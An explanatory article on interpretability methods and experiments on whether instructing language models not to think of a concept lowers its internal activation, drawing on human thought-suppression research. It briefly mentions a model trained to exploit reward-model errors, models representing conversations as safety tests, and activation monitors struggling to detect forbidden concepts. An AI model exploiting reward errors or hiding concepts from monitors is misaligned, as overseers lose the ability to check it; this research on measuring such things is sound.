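# Steering language models away from unwanted internal concepts

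## What does it mean for a concept to be active inside a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and predicts what comes next. In between, it computes many long lists of numbers, and researchers have learned to recognise some concepts in those lists, including concepts that the model never writes down. Some of these concepts are unwanted. For example, a user may have forbidden the topic, or the concept may be a sign that the model has classed the conversation as a safety test. Steering a model away from a concept means changing what the model computes or does so that the concept plays a smaller part. Checking whether the steering has worked requires a way to measure the concept inside the model.

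In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to copy out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. The model copied the sentence and wrote nothing about fruit. The researchers then took the numbers the model had computed partway through the word "crookedly" and translated them into words with a tool they had developed, the Jacobian lens. At several stages of the computation, "orange" was the top-ranked word. "Lemon" also appeared, as did words for the exercise itself, such as "thinking" and "imagery".

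*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes such a word as being on the model's mind. The phrase suggests that the model has experiences, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. They measured a property of some numbers, and other researchers use the same name for other properties of the same numbers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

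A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Sonnet 4.5 splits "crookedly" into more than one token, and the "orange" reading comes from the fragment "ook", after which the model still had to write "edly". For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is a list of usually several thousand numbers. It starts as little more than a code for the token, and each layer of the model in turn reads it and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next.

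Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an instruction about fruit at the top of a prompt can affect the numbers at "ook" many tokens later. Other components work on each token's vector separately. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, compares the residual stream to a memory or communication channel that all these components share.

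Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. A short sentence therefore produces many activations, and a concept can be strong in one and missing from the next. For instance, in the last few layers at the token "ook", the top reading changed from "orange" to "edly", the fragment the model was about to write.

### A concept as a direction

An activation can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in that space, and the further the activation lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions than the individual numbers in an activation, which rarely stand for anything one could name.

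A common method for finding the direction comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "aquariums", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded the activation at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average of the activations recorded in the same way for other words. Much of what the model computes at that token is unrelated to aquariums, such as that it has just read a request in English and is about to reply. The other prompts share these features, so the subtraction removes them and leaves the concept vector. Lindsey made vectors for 50 words in this way and found that adding one to a model's activations, at sufficient strength, made the model's replies more related to the word, which is good evidence that the vector has something to do with the concept.

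Besides the concept, the vector contains whatever else sets that one prompt apart from the others. And because Lindsey subtracted an average rather than an opposite, the reversed vector has no obvious meaning. An aquarium, for example, has no opposite for it to represent.

Researchers usually score an activation against a concept direction using either projection or cosine similarity. Projection measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the activation's length, so it measures how closely the two line up. For example, with a two-number activation (4, 3) and a concept direction (1, 0), which has length 1, the projection is 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4. The activation's length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the cosine similarity is 4 / 5 = 0.8.

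The two scores can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the model starts to process something else as well, and the activation becomes (4, 30). The projection on the concept is still 4, but the cosine has fallen to about 0.13. A researcher who uses cosines would conclude that the concept had faded, while one who uses projections would see no change. Neither would be mistaken, so a claim that a concept "went down" means little without knowing which score was used.

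One also needs to know what baseline the researcher compares the score with. Lindsey scored each activation against the vectors of unrelated words too, to see what score an absent concept gets. Gurnee and colleagues kept the word but used a prompt that didn't tell the model to think about anything.

### What probes and sparse autoencoders detect

A probe is a small classifier for one concept. A researcher collects activations from texts where the concept is present and texts where it is absent, labels them, and fits a weight to each position in the activation vector. If the weighted sum of a new activation passes a threshold, the probe classifies the concept as present. (The weights define a direction, and the weighted sum is the activation's projection onto it, up to scale.) Probes take little compute to run, but each one detects only the concept it was built for. A successful probe shows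 that the information can be recovered from the activation, but not that the model uses it, since the model may compute something at one layer that no later layer uses.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose a concept in advance. It is a network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own direction, and many features turn out to respond to something recognisable. The autoencoder doesn't identify what each feature responds to, and it can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, presents a pipeline in which language models write and score the labels.

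Sparse autoencoders also miss some concepts, and it is hard to predict which. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the known errors of a reward model, the program that grades a model's answers during training. For example, the model habitually added chocolate to recipes. The team's sparse autoencoder, trained on general text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected this habit to the model's other exploits. Someone using it to check for that idea would have found nothing and might have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent it.

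### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from what an activation does to later words. Imagine nudging one number in the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and watching how the final-layer vector shifts, both at that token and at every later token t′. A table of all these sensitivities, with a column for each number one could nudge and a row for each number that could shift in response, is a Jacobian matrix. On any single prompt the table mixes the model's general tendencies with the peculiarities of that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over a thousand prompts and over all pairs of positions:

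J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and over all t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

Here h stands for the residual stream. The first step in reading an activation h(ℓ) is to multiply it by J(ℓ), which estimates what the activation would typically become by the final layer. The model's ordinary last step then rescales the result (norm), multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, and converts the scores into shares that sum to one (softmax).

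lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) · h(ℓ) ) )

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. "Orange" ranked first at "ook" because, across ordinary contexts, an activation like that one makes the model more likely to write "orange" now or later. The activation may still not lead to the word in this particular text. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own direction, called its J-lens vector, which is a row of the matrix W · J(ℓ). One can therefore score an activation against the J-lens vector for "orange" with the same arithmetic as before.

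Leaving out J(ℓ) gives an older tool, the logit lens, which reads every layer as though it were the last. *J-Space* compares the two on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This test used only one prompt, but it was done outside Anthropic, as was a fuller check by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He replicated some of the findings on an open model for a set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reasonably concludes that the method clearly finds something significant, but that it is easy to read too much into explanations that come after the results.

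Only a few J-lens vectors are strong at once, typically about 25 in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. A real activation is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance across activations.

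When Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors by the "Tell me about" method and split them in the same way, only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance lay in the J-space. A concept vector's score for "orange" and the J-lens's score for "orange" therefore largely measure different things, and one could fall while the other stayed the same, which makes it hard to compare studies that use different scores. The small J-space part seems to matter most for what the model reports about itself. The researchers had the model silently pick an item from a category, such as sports, and then tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping the J-space parts of the two concept vectors put the replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders at the same strength.

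The lens also misses things. It has one vector per token, so a concept without a single-token name shows up in pieces or hardly at all. For example, "prompt injection", the trick of hiding commands in text that a model will read, appears as "prompt" and "injection". Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The list also doesn't show how its words relate. This is a real problem for studying prohibitions, because "orange" at the top of the list could come from a representation of oranges or of the order to avoid them.

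### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction small. The reasoning is that a description must have captured what was in the activation if the activation can be rebuilt from it. On the usual scale, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction, their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the descriptions at the end of that line already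 mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to write.

This reasoning is flawed because training never checks whether the sentences are true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges this problem and shows a description that quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain them. Before the main training, the verbalizer learns from example descriptions written by another model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment in which these examples were filled with falsehoods. The finished autoencoder still scored 0.68 on reconstruction, against 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements about the text were implausible. One possible explanation is that a few correct details, above all the final token, provide most of the information the reconstructor needs.

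They used a small and rather old model, Qwen2.5-7B, and even their normal autoencoder made plausible statements only 7.6% of the time. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 does much better. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about the theme of a text are correct, but only 24% of its claims about details are. A mention of oranges in a description is therefore worth checking with another tool, and the lack of one is weak evidence that the concept is gone. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation.

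### Three senses of suppression

Suppressing a concept can mean three things. The model may stop writing the word (suppression in the output), the concept's score may drop relative to some baseline (suppression in the activations), or the concept may stop affecting what the model does (suppression of its influence). The experiments show that these need not occur together, though people tend to assume they do.

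In the citrus case, "orange" was strongly active in the model but absent from its output, so a concept can be active without being written. Lindsey found that in older Claude models, a concept the model was told to think about was still above baseline at the final layer, where it can affect the next word. In Opus 4.1, it had returned to baseline by that layer. He calls the older pattern a "motor impulse" and the newer one "silent".

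Influence is harder to establish because it requires changing the concept and checking whether the behaviour changes too. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The word "spider" appeared on the J-lens but in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they exchanged the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6, which showed that the concept of a spider had influenced the original answer.

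In another experiment, the same kind of exchange changed only part of the model's behaviour. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had been just as visible on the lens in that task. The continuation obviously depended on the language, but through a route that the edit did not affect. A concept can also shape what the model does without appearing on the lens at all. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared on the lens.

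There are also three ways to steer a model, each acting on a different part of the system. An instruction, such as "don't think about aquariums", changes only the prompt. Editing changes the activations while the model runs. Researchers may add or subtract a concept vector (activation steering) or remove the activations' component along it (ablation). Training changes the model's weights, the fixed numbers it uses to compute every activation, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. Any of these methods may suppress a concept in one sense but not in another. For example, training that penalises a model only for writing "orange" does not directly penalise it for representing oranges internally.

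## What happens when people try not to think of something?

Psychologists have long given people instructions like "don't think about aquariums" and counted how often the forbidden thought came back. Purdon (2020) points out in *Thought Suppression* that the results are highly inconsistent, even though the idea that trying to suppress a thought makes it stronger is treated as psychological fact. This popular idea makes it natural to expect the same effect in a language model.

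### The white bear experiments

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked 34 students to sit alone and say whatever came to mind into a tape recorder, for five minutes at a time. After a practice round, 17 of them were told to continue but try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they said "white bear" or thought of one. For the next five minutes they were told to try to think of a white bear, again ringing the bell each time. The other 17 did the same two tasks in the opposite order.

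While trying not to think of the bear, the students still thought of it 6.78 times on average in five minutes, counting both bell rings and spoken mentions. The thought nearly always returned when a student had finished a sentence and fallen silent. Trying to suppress it did make a difference, though, since students who were trying to think of the bear did so about 19 times in five minutes.

After five minutes of suppressing thoughts of the bear, students who were then free to think of it did so an average of 22.06 times, compared with 16.38 times for students who were free to think of it from the start. The students who had suppressed it first also rang the bell more often as this second period went on, while ringing declined in every other condition. Psychologists call this increase after suppression a rebound.

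Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) discuss a weakness of this comparison in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*. One group was asked to think of the bear in the first five minutes and the other in the second five, so the order of the tasks could have affected the counts. Fatigue would probably have lowered the later count, but practice might have raised it. Wegner and colleagues mention a follow-up in which people reported fewer forbidden thoughts if they had not first practised speaking their thoughts aloud.

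The experiment also had no group that was free to think about anything. The 6.78 intrusions therefore show that people can't fully obey the instruction, but not that the instruction made them think of bears more than just mentioning bears would have.

A second experiment, with 49 usable recordings, repeated both conditions and added a third. Students in the new group also began by suppressing the bear, but the experimenter asked them to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. When later told to think of the bear, they did so 21.00 times on average. Students who had suppressed it without a substitute averaged 34.05, and those who had started by thinking of the bear averaged 15.47. Having a substitute thought therefore removed most of the rebound, but it did not reliably reduce intrusions during suppression. Across the three groups, the bear still came to mind about six times in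 five minutes of suppression, though for only about 1.4 seconds each time.

Wegner and colleagues thought the rebound came from how people distract themselves. Someone with no substitute looks around for another topic, such as the light switch, soon finds it dull, tries to remember what the task was, and so thinks of the bear again. The light switch becomes associated with the bear, as does everything else the person tried, so the room is later full of reminders. A person who always goes back to thinking of a Volkswagen forms far fewer of these associations. If this is right, moving to a different room should also weaken the rebound. However, students who mentioned the Volkswagen more often did not go on to think of the bear less, which does not fit this explanation.

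### Ironic process theory

Wegner later proposed a more general explanation in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). According to this theory, an attempt to control one's own mind starts two processes. The operating process searches for thoughts that fit the goal, which for someone avoiding white bears means thoughts about anything else. It is conscious and takes effort. The monitoring process searches for thoughts that don't fit the goal, in this case the bear itself. When it finds one, the operating process goes back to work. The monitoring process is unconscious and takes little effort, so it can continue for as long as the person intends to suppress the thought. (It has nothing to do with the software monitors that read a language model's activations.)

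Searching for the bear primes the idea of a bear, which means the idea comes to mind more easily because it has recently been activated (Wegner, 2009, *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*). The operating process, which searches for distractions, usually more than makes up for this priming. But it has to compete with whatever else the person is doing, and the monitoring process hardly does. Under mental load, such as stress, time pressure or having to remember a number, the search for distractions falters while the search for the bear continues. The forbidden thought can then become more prominent than it is in people who are trying to think of it.

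In *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993), Wegner, Erber and Zanakos tested how mental load affects people's attempts to control their mood. They asked people to recall a happy or sad event while trying to make their mood better or worse. People with no other task succeeded. Those who had to rehearse a nine-digit number at the same time reported that their mood had moved in the opposite direction.

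Some other evidence doesn't depend on people describing their own minds. Wegner's 2009 review describes a word-association task in which, under time pressure, people suppressing a word blurted it out more often than people concentrating on it. People were also slower to name the colour of a suppressed word on a screen, apparently because its meaning caught their attention. In another experiment, speakers described a triangle to a listener who could not see a second, larger triangle nearby. When asked to keep the larger one secret, speakers more often called the first a "small triangle", which gave the secret away. However, Wegner concedes that ironic effects are often small and that researchers often need artificial mental loads or time pressure to produce them.

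### The size of the effects

The theory covers two easily confused effects. Immediate enhancement is an increase in the thought while the person is trying to suppress it, and rebound is an increase after the person stops trying. The theory predicts immediate enhancement only under cognitive load, but rebound with or without it.

Wang and colleagues tested both predictions by pooling 31 studies published between 1987 and 2015. They measured each effect with Cohen's d:

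d = (average in the suppression group − average in the concentration group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here measures how much individuals differ within the groups. A positive d means suppression backfired. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Time of measurement | Number of effects | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
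| During suppression, under load | 7 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression | 41 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

The apparent success of suppression in the first row is unsurprising, because the comparison group was deliberately concentrating on the thought. Wang and colleagues left out comparisons with people who were free to think about anything, which would have been more informative. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, describes a version of the white bear experiment in which the control group hears about the bear and signals any thought of it, but isn't told to seek or avoid such thoughts. She reports that people who are suppressing usually have fewer of these thoughts than the controls. However, one of the three meta-analyses she cites for this is Wang's, so the evidence may be weaker than it sounds.

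In the second row, people under load did worse than people who were trying to think of the thought, as the theory predicts. This result comes from seven effects and 355 people. Five of the seven effects came from indirect measures, such as reaction times, and all five were positive. The other two came from a study in which people reported their own thoughts, and both were negative. Only one of the 35 effects without load came from an indirect measure, and it was also positive, at 0.99. The type of measure may therefore matter as much as the load, as Wang and colleagues point out. People may under-report thoughts they know they aren't supposed to have, or a thought may be easy to trigger without becoming conscious.

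Two of the positive effects come from Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth (2014), who had people try not to think about being evaluated while they were being evaluated. This is the closest human parallel to a model that represents its conversation as a test.

The rebound in the third row is much smaller than the one in the original white bear study, for which Wang and colleagues calculate a d of 0.57. Small studies often get published only if they find an effect, and after a correction for this the rebound fell to −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do, so the rebound may still be real. An earlier meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001), found a small to moderate rebound. But by Niczyporuk's count, 46% of the results in Wang's data pointed the other way.

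When a rebound does occur, a monitoring process might not be the cause. *Taming the white bear* lists several other explanations, including that people find the thought hard to suppress and conclude that they must need to express it. It also proposes its own, which is that people resist pressure, so telling them to avoid a thought can make them disobey. Niczyporuk adds that it's unclear what should count as thinking of a white bear. A participant might ring the bell after briefly thinking of the instruction itself. The Jacobian lens has the same ambiguity when a prompt forbids a concept.

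### Evidence that suppression can work

Another line of research, begun by Anderson and Green in 2001, points to a different conclusion. In a think/no-think experiment, people first learn pairs of words, such as "waffle" and "maple". They then see "waffle" many times, and each time must either think of "maple" or keep it out of mind for a few seconds. Finally, they try to recall the second word of every pair. The baseline is the pairs they learned but did not see in the middle phase. If suppression backfired, people would remember the suppressed words better than the baseline words.

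People who try not to think of something usually remember it slightly worse afterward. In *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, for example, people recalled 89.7% of the words they had suppressed and 95% of the baseline words. Brain imaging studies have found more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex during suppression and less in the hippocampus, which is involved in retrieving memories. Many researchers take this as a sign that people can inhibit a memory directly, without searching for distractions. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* cautions that the imaging doesn't show that every case of forgetting happens through the same causal pathway.

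In *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval Suppression* (2025), Clark and colleagues pooled 500 effects of retrieval suppression on forgetting from 120 studies. The typical effect is modest, with a d of about 0.20 to 0.40, according to Wolsink and colleagues (2026). An earlier meta-analysis, *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (2020), found a similar effect in healthy people (0.28) but, as Niczyporuk notes, no significant effect in clinical and subclinical groups.

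Some attempts to replicate the forgetting effect have failed. *Suppression induced forgetting* (2023) reports a preregistered replication, with methods fixed in advance, that found no forgetting. The researchers ran it online, which may have affected the result. Niczyporuk still considers the forgetting effect more reliable than the rebound, which seems fair on the present evidence. A replication across several laboratories was under way when her review appeared in December 2025.

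In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) applied the method to thoughts people actually wanted to avoid. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 120 adults listed future events, including ones they feared, and chose a reminder word for each. About half then practised suppressing thoughts of the events they feared, and the others practised on neutral events. On each trial they looked at a reminder word for four seconds, recognised the event and tried to stop any further thought of it. They did this 36 times for each event over three days.

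After the training, people recalled fewer key details of the events they had suppressed than of those they had left alone, and the suppressed events had also lost more of their vividness. Only one of the 120 participants recalled more details of suppressed events than before. Of the 61 who suppressed fears, six found those fears more vivid than before, but five said the same about fears they had not suppressed. Three months later, the suppressed and unsuppressed events no longer differed, so the benefit to memory had worn off without a rebound, which would have left the suppressed events more vivid than the others. Participants also reported less anxiety and depression after the training, and the improvement in depression lasted at least three months.

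The two kinds of experiment may disagree for several reasons. White bear participants suppress one thought for minutes, while think/no-think participants suppress about a dozen for seconds each. White bear studies count intrusions as they happen, while think/no-think studies usually test memory later. Anderson and Huddleston put most weight on the wording of the instructions. "Don't think of a white bear" names the bear, so people have to remember what they are avoiding in order to avoid it. A think/no-think instruction shows only the reminder. Niczyporuk doubts that this difference is decisive, because people in think/no-think studies often become aware of the unwanted word and suppress it anyway. The question matters for language models because a prohibition usually contains the forbidden word, which makes it more like the white bear instruction than the think/no-think task.

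### Predictions for language models

Testing these ideas on a model requires two baselines. In the not-named baseline, the prompt doesn't contain the concept at all. In the merely-named baseline, the prompt contains it but gives no instruction to think about it or avoid it. If a prohibition affects models as ironic process theory says it affects people, researchers should find the following:

1. A prohibited concept is more active than in the not-named baseline. This is the easiest prediction to satisfy, because reading the word might be enough to activate the concept.
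2. A prohibited concept is more active than in the merely-named baseline. This would show that the prohibition itself makes things worse. For people, the theory clearly predicts it only under load.
3. A demanding second task, such as mental arithmetic, makes a prohibited concept more active, and does so by more than it would for a concept that the prompt merely names.
4. After the prohibition ends, the concept comes up more often than in a matching conversation that never had one.
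5. Giving the model something else to think about reduces this later rebound. The Volkswagen experiment gives little reason to expect that it would also lower the concept's activation while the prohibition is in force.

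## Does telling a model not to think of a concept lower its activation?

When a prompt forbids a concept, most models represent it far less strongly than when the prompt asks for it, and about as strongly as when the prompt never names it. Very few models represent it more weakly than that. The first of the five predictions, that a prohibited concept is more active than one the prompt doesn't name, therefore holds for some models, by a small margin. The second prediction, which compares a prohibited concept with one the prompt merely names, is harder to judge because almost nobody has run the right comparison.

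### The copying task

Lindsey introduced the basic experiment in 2025 and ran it on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. He asked the model to copy a short sentence, such as "The old photograph brought back forgotten memories", and write nothing else. In the same prompt, he told it either to think about an unrelated word while writing or not to think about it. The model writes the same text either way, so any difference between the activations on those tokens must come from the instruction.

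For each token of the copied sentence, he computed the cosine similarity between the activation and the word's concept vector. As a baseline, he used the scores of 100 unrelated words, such as "islands" and "pepper". In Opus 4.1, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, "aquariums" scored high when he told the model to think about it. The score rose sharply on some tokens and barely changed on others, with no pattern he could see. When he told the model not to think about aquariums, the score was lower but still slightly above zero.

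On average, every Claude model Lindsey tested showed the same ordering, with the concept's activation above baseline under "think" and lower under "don't think". In most models, it was still above baseline under "don't think". The gap between the two instructions appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. This gap was typically larger in the older and less capable models, the opposite of what one would expect if this were a skill that improves with general ability.

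Lindsey also replaced the instruction with an incentive. He told the model that if it thought about aquariums while writing, it would be rewarded or punished, he would be happy or sad, or he would donate to charity or to terrorist organisations. In Opus 4.1, the gap between the good and bad outcomes was nearly the same as the gap between the direct instructions. Statements such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" differed little or not at all from their positive versions, and promising the model a reward if the user thought about aquariums also made little difference. A negative word next to the concept therefore can't explain the main result. The model's activations change much more when the prompt is about what the model itself should think about.

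In the last layers, the concept's activation fell to baseline in Opus 4.1 but not in the Claude 3 models. Lindsey suggests a mundane explanation, that a more capable model may be more certain which word to write next, and the representation of that word may overwhelm all others just before the output.

### Why the gap does not show suppression

To measure how much "don't think" suppresses a concept, a researcher has to compare its score with the scores from prompts that never name the concept and prompts that merely name it. Suppose a concept scores 0.10 under "think" and 0.03 under "don't think". If it also scores 0.03 when the prompt never names it, the prohibition has not pushed it below its normal level, and the whole gap comes from the "think" instruction raising the score. If it scores 0.06 when the prompt merely names it, the prohibition has halved the score that naming it would otherwise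 produce. Both can be true of the same model, and a researcher who has only the "think" and "don't think" scores can't establish either.

Lindsey's main experiment has only the first two, plus the unrelated words. The unrelated words are a rough substitute for a baseline in which the concept isn't named, because some concept vectors match ordinary text more closely than others. His list of concepts includes "memories", which would probably score high on the sentence about the old photograph whatever the instruction was.

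Some researchers measure the gap itself. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman subtracted the cosine similarity under "don't think" from the cosine similarity under "think" at each token and averaged the differences. Both prompts name the concept, so the effect of naming it cancels out, but the measure can't show which of the two scores changed. They had trained Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to detect concept vectors that they added to its activations. The trained model detected them every time, yet its gap did not change significantly. The training might have affected how the model raises and suppresses a concept in ways that offset each other, though nothing suggests that it did.

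### Replications on open models

A 2026 replication on Gemma 3 27B used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 50 sentences and added the missing baseline prompt, which asked for the sentence without naming the concept. The effect of "think" began to rise at about layer 30 of 62 and levelled off after layer 40. With "don't think", the cosine similarity was barely above the baseline, and the increase was at most a tenth of the increase with "think".

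The same replication compared several ways of reading the activations. Vectors made by the "Tell me about" method were poor at separating text about a concept from unrelated text, so the main results use vectors taken from the tokens of the concept word itself. Both kinds of vector showed an effect in the same direction, but it was small compared with the ordinary variation in the scores. The effect was much clearer with a natural language autoencoder. Another language model rated each of the autoencoder's descriptions from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the concept.

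| Prompt | Average rating per token | Average of the highest rating in each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the concept | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Concept not named | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The gap between the two instructions is 53.2 points, all of it due to "think", since "don't think" also raised the rating slightly. The second column shows that this small increase came from isolated tokens whose descriptions mentioned the concept when those of neighbouring tokens did not. These ratings cover only eight concepts and 16 sentences. A check with sparse autoencoders agreed with them. The features for a concept were active under "think" and almost never under "don't think", but only a few of those features had been verified by hand.

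The instructions also changed the model's output. In 712 of 2,500 "think" trials, Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly, usually because it added the concept. It failed in only four of the 2,500 "don't think" trials, and in all four the sentence contained the forbidden word. When told not to think of bread, for example, it changed "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" to "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". The analysis excluded all inexact copies. The excluded "think" trials are probably those where the concept was strongest, so the effect of "think" may be larger than reported.

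A second replication covered 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with between 0.3 billion and 235 billion parameters. All of them represented the concept above baseline when told to think about it. When told not to, their scores were close to the range for unrelated words, and often slightly above zero. The gap between the two conditions was somewhat smaller with incentives than with instructions, and much smaller with the control phrasings, as in Claude. The gap showed no clear trend with model size. Since even models with under a billion parameters show the effect, it probably doesn't require anything as sophisticated as a model observing its own states.

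Some of the Qwen3 models also showed the late fading that Lindsey saw in Opus 4.1, most clearly the two largest, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. This allowed a test of his explanation that confidence about the next word overwhelms the concept. If he is right, a concept should fade at about the layer where the model becomes confident. The two layers were only weakly related in two of the models and not significantly related in the rest. This counts somewhat against the explanation, although the layer where confidence formed varied so little from word to word that a relationship would have been hard to see.

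The open models differed from Claude mainly when told not to think of a concept. The concept's activation stayed noticeably above baseline in most Claude models, but hardly above it in the open models. This may reflect a difference between the models themselves, but the baselines also differed, and the evidence doesn't separate the two explanations.

### The 25-model benchmark

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned the copying task into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open models from seven families, with between 4 billion and 744 billion parameters. They combined 50 neutral sentences with ten concrete concepts, such as bread, denim and volcanoes, and made the concept vectors by Lindsey's method. Their not-named baseline was the same prompt without the instruction. They scored the activations by projection, averaged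 over the copied sentence, and discarded trials in which the model copied badly.

Five of their six measures use a quantity called d′, which puts an effect in units of ordinary variation. For the two simplest measures it is:

d′ = (average projection with the instruction − average projection without it) / standard deviation without it

The standard deviation here measures how much the baseline score varies from sentence to sentence. A d′ of 2 means the instruction moved the concept's score by two standard deviations. The sixth measure, Dial Rank, is a rank correlation that equals 1 if the model puts four requested levels of intensity in the right order every time.

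| Measure | What it tests | Lowest and highest score | Score that counts as full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Does "think about" raise the concept above baseline? | 0.74 to 16.06 | 16.4 |
| Suppress | Does "do not think about" push it below baseline? | −0.35 to 1.45 | 3.0 |
| Dial Rank | Do requests for intensity 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce rising levels? | 0.35 to 1.00 | 1 |
| Temporal Control | Is the concept concentrated in the requested part of the sentence? | −0.22 to 6.77 | 6.90 |
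| Coverage | How far does "think about" raise it on the weakest type of word? | −0.54 to 4.03 | 4.11 |
| Layer Targeting | Is the concept concentrated at the requested layer? | −0.035 to 0.054 | 5.0 |

As the first two rows show, the median model raised a concept by 8.14 when the prompt asked for it but lowered it by only 0.21 when the prompt forbade it. Even 0.21 is a generous estimate, because Kowalski and colleagues took each model's score from its best layer, and the best of many layers will usually show a small positive result by chance. Six models had negative scores, meaning that their activation for the forbidden concept was above baseline on average at every layer they analysed. Qwen 3-Coder 480B had the lowest score, at −0.35.

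Gemma 4 31B is the one clear exception. It scored 1.45 on Suppress, while no other model scored above 0.56. It was also unusually bad at raising a concept, with an Engage score of only 1.38. The prohibition may have pushed the concept below its normal level, but the baseline prompt contains no extra instruction, and adding any instruction might change the activations. A simple test would be to forbid a different concept and measure the original one.

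*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) summarises the benchmark's result as the forbidden concept's activation returning to its level when nobody had mentioned the concept. This is fair for a typical model, and it fits with the fact that several kinds of activation monitor had difficulty finding the forbidden concept. But the result partly depends on how activation is measured. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the forbidden concept's cosine similarity stayed above baseline, while its projection came back close to baseline because the activation vectors became shorter. Lindsey used cosine similarity, which may partly explain why he found more of the forbidden concept remaining in Claude.

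### What the overall score measures

To combine the six measures, Kowalski and colleagues first convert each one to a common scale:

p = 1/2 + score / (2 × score that counts as full control)

A score of zero gives p = 0.5, and full control gives p = 1. They then calculate the controllability score as S = 2G − 1, where G is the geometric mean of the six values of p. A model with no control gets 0 and one with perfect control gets 1. They chose a geometric mean so that a model couldn't get a high score from a single measure.

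Llama 3.1 8B had the highest S, although it is one of the oldest and smallest models in the group. Its six values of p, in table order, are about 0.93, 0.57, 1.00, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.50. Their geometric mean is 0.77, which gives an S of 0.538. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest S, 0.059.

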